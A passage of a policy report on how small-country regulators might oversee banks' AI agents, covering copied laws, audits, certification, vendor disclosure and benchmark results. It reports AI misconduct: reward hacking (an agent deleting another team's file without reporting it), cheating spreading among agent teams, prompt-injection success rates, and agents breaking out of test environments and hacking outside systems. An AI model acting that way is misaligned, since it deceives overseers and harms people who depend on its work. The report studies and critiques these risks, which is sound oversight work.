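The Brussels effect could protect people in countries that don't copy European laws. Global companies that have to meet strict rules in Europe often follow them everywhere, because making one version of a product costs less than making several. Governments may then pass similar laws, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them. If this worked for agents, a vendor would build safeguards to meet European rules, and a bank in a small market would get them without its own regulator having to act.

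Copying a law saves little compared with the cost of enforcing it, because a country drafts a law once but has to enforce it every year. Suppose writing a law from scratch costs $1 million and adapting a foreign one costs $100,000. The $900,000 saved would fund Kenya's ODPC, which has a budget of about $7 million, for less than seven weeks. A small change to a copied text can also reverse its effect, as with Kenya's "whichever is lower" rule on fines.

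### How far the Brussels effect reaches an agent

Bradford's theory has five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a market too valuable for companies to leave, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to offer different versions in different markets. Bradford calls this last condition non-divisibility.

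Europe still has the market. CER's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* argued in January 2025 that the main drivers of the effect were largely intact, including the EU's position as the world's largest importer of digital services. Its capacity and political will look weaker for AI than for privacy, because the AI Office is short of staff and the EU has postponed many of the AI Act's duties. But non-divisibility matters most for agents, and it holds for only some parts of them:

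| Part of the agent | Who controls it | Can it differ by country? | Would a strict EU rule help a bank elsewhere? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The underlying model | Model provider | Only at great expense, if the rule means retraining the model | Probably |
| The software that records actions | Platform vendor | Yes, but there is little reason to remove it | Probably, if the bank switches it on |
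| Default settings and data location | Platform vendor | Easily | Only if the vendor chooses |
| Tools, permissions and approval steps | The bank | They differ at every bank | No |

A vendor can set different defaults in different markets, as Microsoft did when it left Anthropic's models switched off for customers in the EU and the UK. Permissions are the easiest part of the product to vary, because each customer sets its own. A bank in Nairobi can buy the same agent as a bank in Frankfurt and give it access to every loan file on the first day.

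Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, an analysis of the draft Act, predicted a similar split. A platform such as LinkedIn would find it hard to follow the EU's rules only in Europe because it uses data from one worldwide network. A developer that builds a separate hiring system for each client could follow them in Europe alone. The developer might keep logs everywhere, because the software already exists and logs are useful, but it would probably skip human oversight and active quality management outside Europe because they cost money each time. A bank's agent is more like these hiring systems than like LinkedIn.

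*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, as Bradford's theory would predict. It found few signs of the AI Act's influence. Mistral, an EU company, was the only provider to refer to the Act explicitly, and did so in a supplementary document. This is a weak test of the Act's influence, because a privacy policy isn't the obvious place to discuss it and many of the Act's duties hadn't started. The study also doesn't measure what the companies' products do.

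Governments have also been slow to copy the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed laws that resemble it, while similar bills in Canada and Brazil had stalled. South Korea borrowed the Act's language of risk and transparency but left out its heavy pre-launch checks. It capped fines at 30 million won (about €21,000), which is lower than Kenya's cap although South Korea is much richer.

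### Binding rules and working institutions

Critics of copied laws worry more about what happens after the laws pass than about their text. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) collects their concerns, which include different social norms, different economies and a lack of enforcement capacity.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. Researchers in 135 countries answered questionnaires about public documents and government activity between November 2023 and September 2025, and a second team reviewed their answers. Developing countries, which the index calls the Global South, had frameworks covering an average of 4.7 policy areas, up from 2.5 in the first edition. However, 78 per cent of that coverage was non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North.

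The index also counted 76 cases in which a country gained enforceable rules in a policy area, 67 in the Global North and nine in the Global South. The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of the North's gains, because the index counts it separately for each member state and policy area. Without the Act, the North leads by 16 to nine. The data also predate the EU's decision to postpone the Act's high-risk duties, so some of the 51 gains probably come from rules that companies don't have to follow until December 2027 or later.

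Even if an AI framework is non-binding, the bank must still comply with data protection law. The index's findings on implementation are more worrying. Researchers found evidence that governments were implementing 55 per cent of existing frameworks worldwide and 45 per cent of those in the Global South. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had independent oversight bodies. The researchers relied on public evidence, so they would have missed some unpublicised enforcement, but a government is unlikely to keep the existence of an oversight body secret.

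Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, look more closely at four countries:

| Country | Document | What it promised | Position in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh | AI policy, early 2026 | Seven regulatory bodies and an oversight committee with court-like powers | One proposed body likely to start with about a dozen officials on loan from a ministry |
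| Ghana | AI strategy, 2023 | A Responsible AI Office | Cabinet approved the strategy in February 2026, but the office did not exist |
| Rwanda | AI policy, 2023 | A Responsible AI Office, within a plan costing $76.5 million | Office not open; the latest funding figure, from 2023, was $1.2 million |
| Indonesia | AI strategy, 2020 | An AI Ethics Council | Council did not exist |

Chowdhury and Das used to be civil servants in Bangladesh, so they know what happens to such plans inside a ministry. But their title overstates the case. All four documents are policies or strategies, which impose no duties on a bank, so a missing office isn't the same as an unenforced law. Indonesia's data protection law, which has been in force since 2024 without a working authority, would have been a better example. The Rwandan funding figure also dates from the year the government approved the policy, too early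 to expect much money to have arrived.

The comparison also doesn't show that borrowing caused the delays, because it doesn't include countries that wrote their rules from scratch. The EU wrote its own, and Chowdhury and Das report that only eight of its 27 member states had formally designated enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline. Setting up institutions seems to be slow whether or not the rules are borrowed.

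They advise funding one regulator properly, training officials before deploying AI, and concentrating on two or three sectors. This approach would suit the supervision of agents. A country with twelve people who can read an action log would get more from them by putting them in one authority that starts with banks than by spreading them across seven new bodies.

### Adding AI rules to data protection law

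Several African governments are changing their existing data protection laws instead of waiting for an AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy organisation, studied this approach in seven African countries in March 2026. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* describes the findings and lists Angola, Botswana, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria, Seychelles and South Africa as revising their laws.

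Angola's revision goes furthest. It would let people refuse or challenge decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them, and it would require companies to explain the logic behind such decisions. Botswana replaced its 2018 law in 2024 with one that has clearer rules on the regulator's independence and makes impact assessments mandatory. Changes like these would give the bank new duties under an authority it already knows, which already has a register and powers.

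The new rules partly support TechCabal's claim that African governments "are not copying global models". Ghana's proposal to treat personal data as property has no equivalent in the GDPR. But Angola's right to refuse automated decisions closely resembles one in the GDPR, and TechCabal itself notes that the Angolan provisions mirror parts of the AI Act. These governments seem, sensibly, to be borrowing only the useful parts of foreign laws.

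Other countries have also taken this approach. Adams and colleagues list Ethiopia's data protection law and Kyrgyzstan's new digital code among the exceptions to the Global South's reliance on non-binding rules. The Ethiopian law lets people ask for human intervention in an automated decision, and the Kyrgyz code lets them object to one and appeal to a regulator or a court.

Mercy King'Ori, who leads the Forum's work in Africa, said the main challenge has been regulators' capacity and that most of these institutions are "still quite young". New duties under an old law add to the workload of the same few people. Data protection law also doesn't cover everything an agent can do wrong. If a bank's agent pays an invoice from a company that doesn't exist, the loss may be large but may not involve personal data. Data protection law remains the main tool for now, although a Kenyan senator introduced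 a separate AI bill in February 2026.

### How often anyone checks the systems in use

A country can copy a law or set up a new office without anyone examining a working system. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for published external audits and assessments from the past decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty. Latin America's public sector alone has at least 234 documented algorithms.

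The exact number depends on how one counts. Counting each system separately would take the total past twenty, since Chile's GobLab has published summaries of its assessments of more than a dozen systems and Eticas, which produced the paper, has assessed thirteen. Eticas also earns money from audits, so it has an interest in showing that there are too few. Still, most systems would remain unexamined even if the count were several times higher.

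An audit by Eticas shows what a regulator can miss by relying on a vendor's reported performance score. Eticas examined a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases. But the system was predicting whether a child would enter a programme that separated children from their families, which happened to only about three children in a thousand. Predicting such a rare event inflates the score, because correctly ranking the very large number of low-risk children raises it. At the threshold that triggered alerts, the system missed about one in four of the children who were later separated from their families. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released it, so outsiders can't tell whether they fixed anything.

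Eticas assessed a system that gives farming advice in Kenya and India. The team behind the system had worked hard on the accuracy of its answers but had no structured defence against prompt injection and no plan for AI incidents. A bank whose agent reads customers' mail could easily have the same gaps, and a review of only the quality of the agent's replies would miss them.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the problem is funding, not capacity, because skills develop once somebody pays for audits. Their own projects partly support this, since small teams did the work on modest budgets and each project happened because a development bank or aid agency paid for it. But funding an audit doesn't give the regulator staff who can interpret the results or the legal power to act on them.

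Copying a bad audit law may not help a country much. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered had published one. Nigeria requires firms to file audits with its data protection commission, which can at least see which large firms have filed nothing.

### What a small authority could adopt for agents

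An authority that wants more specific rules for agents has several foreign texts to choose from:

| Text | Who wrote it | What it asks of the bank | What a local inspector could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore's framework for agents | IMDA, a government agency, with feedback from companies | Limit what the agent can do, have people approve important actions, test it and train its users | Permissions, approval records, test results and notices |
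| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC | Run a documented system for managing AI risks | Whether the certificate covers this agent, and whether the documents match its settings |
| EU AI Act | The EU's lawmakers, with technical detail left to standards bodies | Tell customers they are dealing with AI; if the agent helps decide on credit, also oversee it and keep its logs | The notice, easily; the high-risk duties, with difficulty until the standards exist |
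| US risk management framework | NIST, a federal agency | Identify, measure and manage risks, voluntarily | Mainly documents |

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework is the only one of these texts written specifically for agents, and it is the easiest to base an inspection on. It has four parts, according to the ministry's 22 January announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026).

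The first is to limit risk beforehand by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. At the bank, an inspector could export the permission settings and ask why an agent that changes addresses can open loan files.

The second part is to make people accountable by deciding which actions need human approval. The inspector could try a large refund in a test account and see whether the software waits for a clerk to approve it.

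The third covers technical controls, including tests before launch and a list of approved services. She could read the test results and have the test agent call a service that isn't on the list.

The fourth is to inform and train the people who use the agent. She could read the notice to customers and ask a clerk what to do when the agent makes a mistake.

IMDA updated the framework on 20 May. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the new version makes logging and monitoring core components of an agent and separates the responsibilities of platform providers from those of companies that build applications on the platform. The new version also recommends tracking how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond.

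The rejection rate and response time would help an inspector spot clerks who approve everything. If the bank's agent proposes 5,000 refunds a month and 1 per cent are wrong, a clerk who checks them properly should reject about 50. If she rejects none and usually answers within three seconds, she almost certainly isn't reading them. A low rejection rate alone would prove less, because the agent might make few mistakes.

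The May version also warns that staff may forget how to do the work by hand, which would make a stop order harder to carry out.

The framework is voluntary, so a bank elsewhere could ignore it. An authority could change that by announcing that it will use the four parts to judge whether a bank has taken the security measures data protection law already requires. The case studies that companies and government agencies contributed to the May version are useful as examples, but the authority should be more cautious about them because an organisation is unlikely to volunteer a deployment that went badly.

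### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard that requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own performance and correct problems. A private certifier can confirm that the organisation does these things.

A certificate would save an inspector some time, because a certified bank should already have a list of its AI systems and a risk assessment for each. But as Galdon Clavell and Magaard stress, certification under the standard covers an organisation's processes and documents, not how any system behaves. A bank could follow its procedure, record that an AI agent has access to every account, accept the risk and keep its certificate.

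The vendor's certificate is even less useful, because it covers the vendor's processes and not the permissions the bank chose. An inspector who receives one should ask which organisation, product and activities it covers.

Cost is another problem. Recognised accreditation bodies and the certifiers they approve are almost all in rich countries, and India's national accreditation body has only recently begun adapting its system. A bank in a small market would probably have to hire a foreign firm. The bank would also choose and pay that firm, which creates the same conflict of interest that led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report false readings.

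ISO certification doesn't satisfy the EU's AI Act either. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that only the EU's own harmonised standards, once adopted, will give a company a legal presumption that it complies. An authority could therefore use ISO certificates to decide whom to inspect first, but it shouldn't exempt certified banks from inspection.

### The EU AI Act and its late standards

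The AI Act is binding and detailed, but it leaves out much of the detail that an inspector needs. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be accurate but relies largely on technical standards to explain how a company can show this. The standards bodies missed their deadline and, according to Chowdhury and Das in April 2026, were aiming for late 2026. A country that copied the Act today would get the general duties without the tests for checking whether companies meet them.

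According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the EU has also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 through an amending regulation, 2026/1744. These systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that European banks welcomed the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment postponed these demands without fixing the problem. Whether or not the Act demands too much, a small country that copied the original timetable could have its banks face the duties before Europe's do, with no European cases to learn from.

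Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's involvement in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. Brookings points out that European and international standards bodies work closely together, which gives large foreign companies a way to take part. A company can send engineers to meetings for years, but an authority with a hundred staff can hardly spare one, so it will usually import a standard that others have negotiated.

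Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This rule is easy to copy, and an inspector anywhere could check a similar one by writing to the bank and reading the reply. Enforcing it would cost almost nothing, though the protection is modest, since the customer whose hospital details went to a stranger gains little from knowing that an AI sent them.

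### The state of American standards

The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a small regulator less help with agents. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* reported in August 2026 that NIST was revising the main framework and that its generative AI supplement only partially covers agents. The federal government has also moved away from strict rules, with the Trump administration telling agencies to "remove barriers" to AI, according to CEPA.

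A bank that already uses NIST's framework can keep using it. The framework gives staff a common vocabulary for risks, and an inspector can ask to see the risk assessments staff wrote with it. But an authority that built a detailed checklist on the current version might soon have to redo it. The authority would do better to start with permissions, approvals and logs, which it will need to inspect whatever NIST decides.

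### Companies and donors behind national strategies

Foreign influence on AI rules often begins before anyone drafts a law, when a ministry asks for help with a national strategy. Nigeria is the clearest example of industry's role. Chowdhury and Das write that the country's 2025 AI strategy was guided by a Google report that recommended putting cloud services first. Citing the journal *Just Security*, they add that Google committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy. That is more than Rwanda had raised for its entire AI policy by 2023.

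Google sells cloud services, so it has a clear conflict of interest, though the advice could still be right. Indonesia suffered a major breach of its National Data Centre in 2024, and a government that can't protect its own servers may be safer renting someone else's. But a ministry that hears only from the seller won't learn much about the drawbacks, including that more of the evidence an investigator needs may end up abroad.

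Aid agencies have no cloud services to sell, but they have influence because a ministry with no AI specialists may have nobody else to ask. UNESCO and Germany's aid agency GIZ worked with Bangladesh, Ghana and Rwanda on AI governance. Chowdhury and Das accept that the agencies' expertise is real but doubt that borrowed designs can work without local foundations.

The trouble may lie more in what donors choose to fund. Canadian and British aid helped pay for the index by Adams and colleagues. In a foreword to it, Vilas Dhar, who himself heads a foundation that funds AI projects, writes that funders prefer literacy campaigns and meetings, which are easy to measure, and are slower to support oversight and redress.

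Critics also disagree about how much choice small countries have. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) accuses the EU of imposing its rules through conditions on market access, without giving the people affected a say. *The Differentiated Global South* (2026), by Cai and Guan of Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that developing countries have "limited but meaningful agency" and can adapt foreign rules to local needs and bargain through regional groups. The African data laws fit this account better than ITIF's. But Cai and Guan also write from a national perspective, and their description of China's governance initiative is noticeably warm.

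Galdon Clavell and Magaard want donors to make independent evaluation a condition of funding and to require in the contract, before the results are known, that they be published. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome its aims but fear that many public services will end up relying on one company's model, tested against that company's own benchmarks.

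Cai and Guan recommend contract clauses that prevent such lock-in. A ministry could also publish what each outside adviser paid for and which passages it proposed, so that readers can see who suggested a cloud-first policy.

Conditions on aid would seldom apply to the bank's AI agent, because the bank buys it with its own money. But if the bank borrows from a development lender, the lender could require an independent check of the agent as a term of the loan.

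## Tests and surveys of vendors' and deployers' own controls

An authority that can't inspect many agents could rely on companies to inspect their own. Under self-regulation, vendors and deployers set the rules and tests, then check the results themselves or choose who does.

### The case for self-regulation

A vendor has its agent's code, test results and records of past failures, while an authority in another country usually has only the public documentation. The vendor can also act faster. If it learns that its agent can be made to follow instructions hidden in emails, it can change the software for every customer that night, whereas an authority might need months to issue an order that binds one bank. The vendor also has money at stake, because a bank whose agent refunds the wrong people will look for another supplier.

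US agencies reasoned similarly about websites in the 1990s. According to *Self Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (2023), they feared that direct regulation would hinder innovation, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pointed to how quickly the internet was changing. AI agents are probably changing even faster than the internet was then.

But customers can only punish a vendor for faults they can see. The bank will notice missing money but may not notice a leak of hospital details, and the patient, who would mind most, isn't the vendor's customer. Vendors therefore probably have a stronger incentive to prevent wrong payments than leaks. Banks also need to be able to compare agents before buying one, which depends on what vendors disclose.

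### What vendors disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers say publicly about 30 prominent agents. Thirteen are platforms for enterprise agents (including Microsoft's Copilot Studio), 12 are chat products, and five control a web browser or a device. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, from where the developer is incorporated to how a user can stop the agent. They used public information up to the end of 2025 and gave developers four weeks to correct it, but only four sent substantive comments.

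| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| A safety evaluation of the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| No compliance standard documented | 5 |
| Detailed record of actions available to the user | 10 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented default of telling people they are dealing with AI | 21 |

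Security and management certificates are much more common than published safety tests. HubSpot, which sells a platform for marketing and customer-service agents, lists several compliance certifications. It also says that an outside firm tried to break into its agent product, but it gives no method or results, so a bank could not tell whether the agent passed.

The enterprise platforms disclosed less than the chat products. The researchers found no information for 66 per cent of the platforms' safety fields, compared with 44 per cent for the chat products. The four agents with their own safety evaluations all come from companies that develop leading models, and none is a platform that a bank would use to build a customer-service agent.

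The platforms also leave much of the work of controlling agents to the deployer. Several, including Copilot Studio, can start an agent when an email arrives and let it finish without human involvement. Seven of the 13 offer optional guardrails but document no way to isolate the agent from other systems. On some, the only documented way to stop one agent is to stop all of them or withdraw the deployment. A bank told to keep its agent from amending accounts would have to restrict the agent's permissions.

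A vendor with an empty field may still have tested in private and shown the results to large customers. Staufer and colleagues also deliberately left out tests of the underlying models. They didn't test the agents themselves, so the index measures openness more than safety. It covers only agents that attract heavy public interest or come from a large or well-known developer, so a small supplier in Nairobi or Jakarta wouldn't appear.

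Nearly all the agents in the index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A small authority can therefore learn something about most of the agents its banks are likely to buy by testing a few models.

### How often models cheat

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own tests of AI models. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call "reward hacking". The term covers tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

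*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

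| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Twenty-five scenarios with five repeats make at least 125 runs per model, so a score of 0.8 per cent could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated once. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between 4 per cent and 50 per cent, however, is too large to be due to chance.

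A model's version matters as much as the company that makes it. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and the cheating rates of Google's models span most of the range. An authority should therefore ask a bank exactly which model version it uses, though the bank may not know, because some platforms, including HubSpot's, choose the model automatically.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A bank might choose one to keep customers' data in the country, but that model would cheat more often than the best closed ones. An authority that presses banks to keep data in the country should know about this drawback.

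### What the 25 scenarios say about a bank's agent

Multiplying the rates of 0.8 and 62.8 per cent by the bank's workload would not show how often its agent cheats. A test scenario has to leave room for cheating in order to measure it, but some of the bank's tasks, such as correcting an address, leave very little. Others leave plenty, such as clearing the complaints queue, where an agent could close complaints without answering them. The bank's true rate depends on its instructions, its permissions and how it measures success, none of which Gray Swan tested.

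The ranking may carry over better than the rates, because a model that often takes shortcuts in 11 environments will probably take some in a twelfth. But results also depend on the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models did. Those models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that lead Gray Swan's table. At least one, GPT-5.4, is older than the leaders in Gray Swan's test, so either the newer models or the different tasks could explain the contrast.

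Cheating can also distort the capability scores that vendors advertise. NIST (2025) explains that loopholes in a test can penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely. A bank that picks the highest-scoring agent may be picking the one that exploited those loopholes most effectively.

A model that rarely cheats when tested alone may cheat more often in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those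 that had seen an empty record.

These agents worked on tasks with automated checks, and results may differ at a bank's refund desk. But six of the platforms in the AI Agent Index already support a protocol that lets agents work together. A bank that uses a team of agents should probably delete rejected work from their shared memory rather than just label it.

### Attacks by email

For an agent that reads customers' mail, Gray Swan's test of prompt injection may matter more than its test of cheating. The tracker gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts this chance at 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, both open-weight models. The lowest figure was 2.3 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon,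 with Claude models close behind. Google's newest models did better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on prompt injection but worse on cheating, so a bank cannot identify the safest model from a single score.

Even 2.3 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can send far more than 15 emails. Suppose that every attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that the attacks are independent. Then

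*1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.023, so p ≈ 0.00155*

One attack in about 645 would succeed. An attacker who sent 1,000 different ones would have a 79 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attacks aren't independent and the bank's mail filter would stop some of them. It suggests that a bank shouldn't rely on the model's resistance alone and still needs to limit what the agent can do after reading a message.

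Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some reason not to offend them. However, it has a written conflict-of-interest policy and has published very poor scores for well-known companies. Outsiders can't fully check the tests, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train models on them.

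By contrast, anyone can download the test environments and the records of what the agents did from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026). The test plants detectable shortcuts in coding and computer tasks, so software can identify cheating without a human or AI judge. Publishing these materials lets sceptics repeat the work, but a developer could also train a model to avoid the planted shortcuts. An authority would benefit from looking at both public and private tests.

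### The EU's code of practice

Companies have also promised to test their models, most importantly by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers of such models can meet their duties under the AI Act. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, while others can show compliance in another way.

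By August 2025 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but the AI Office had no agreed set of measures to check the company against.

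The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test models with tools attached, as in an agent, not only with single questions. Under the code, independent outside evaluators also have a role in the assessment, and developers should keep monitoring a model after release.

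Little of this would catch a hospital bill sent to the wrong person. The code covers risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society, and an ordinary leak at one bank is much smaller. The bank still benefits indirectly, because a model that resists misuse and stays within its instructions makes a better agent. If a vendor has signed the code, an authority also has reason to expect that tests exist and could ask the vendor for a summary of them.

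### Outside assessors inside the labs

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outsiders look at much more than their published models. The first large test of this access came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was on contract to it.

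The reviewers had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and 1,300 reasoning transcripts to review, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven seconds per message or file, with no time left for the transcripts, so they must have relied on sampling or software for much of the material. They also looked mainly at one week in July, although OpenAI's teams had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May.

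OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. This statement is useful because readers can judge how much the redactions matter without seeing what was removed.

More permanent arrangements followed in the autumn:

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
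| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI did so in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* points out that Anthropic had incidents of its own to explain, because Claude models had started hacking outside systems three times during tests.

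These assessors see evidence that no small authority could obtain, and they have published embarrassing findings. But each company decides whom to admit and can presumably end the arrangement. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, told Axios that the industry needs rules "that are enforced uniformly and fairly". The assessors study the developer's models and internal agents, so they would not discover, for example, that a bank in Accra had given its agent access to every loan file.

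### What happened with privacy seals

Paid certification has a longer record among websites. From the late 1990s, firms such as TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to show that they handled personal data properly. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

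*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), an earlier version, gives the design and counts. It covers about half a million popular websites and uses data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each web form a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed sites' programs on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman then compared the results with the lists of certified sites.

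| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

For a seal to be good news, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

*P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)*

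For TRUSTe, the first figure was 0.17 per cent and the second 0.38 per cent, so sites with the seal were more likely to be dubious than sites without it. Edelman explains this as adverse selection: TRUSTe did little checking, so dubious sites could easily get a seal, and they may have had the most to gain from looking respectable. The result held after he allowed for a site's popularity and for whether it offered downloads or sign-up forms, which give a site more ways to fail.

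TRUSTe had little incentive to be strict, because websites paid it up to $7,999 a year and it earned nothing from turning a site away. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of these findings, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Even if both claims are true, the seal could still be a bad sign, because a site can fix its privacy policy and keep sending junk mail. SiteAdvisor measured practices that TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. In 2014, without admitting wrongdoing, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped the annual reviews it promised for sites carrying its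 seal.

BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and its sites look safer in the table. But only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, so the difference could be chance, and Edelman's regressions don't rule that out. The stricter seal also attracted few sites, had a backlog of applications and eventually closed to new applicants.

Later evidence is not much more encouraging. Listokin's *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security* found that busier websites were more likely to adopt voluntary standards and that trade association membership had no effect on privacy and security performance.

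AI agents with a seal could also turn out worse than those without one if the certifier relies on what applicants say about themselves. A seal might be more reliable if the certifier tested a working agent, published failures and let somebody else recheck a sample. An authority could require the same of licensed auditors like Nigeria's. It shouldn't assume that certified agents are worse, since a website seal in 2006 was a different product. But it shouldn't inspect them less often until it has checked a random sample of certified and uncertified agents.

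### What deployers say about their own controls

There is much less evidence about the companies that use agents. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. The figure also doesn't show how many of these companies keep a list of their agents, limit the agents' access, save their logs or have people approve their actions.

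There seems to be no good public survey of vendors' and deployers' own controls on AI agents in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. The nearest evidence is Hong Kong's check of 60 organisations, which covered AI in general rather than agents specifically. An authority could run its own survey cheaply, but it should expect the answers to be too favourable, even from companies that answer honestly.

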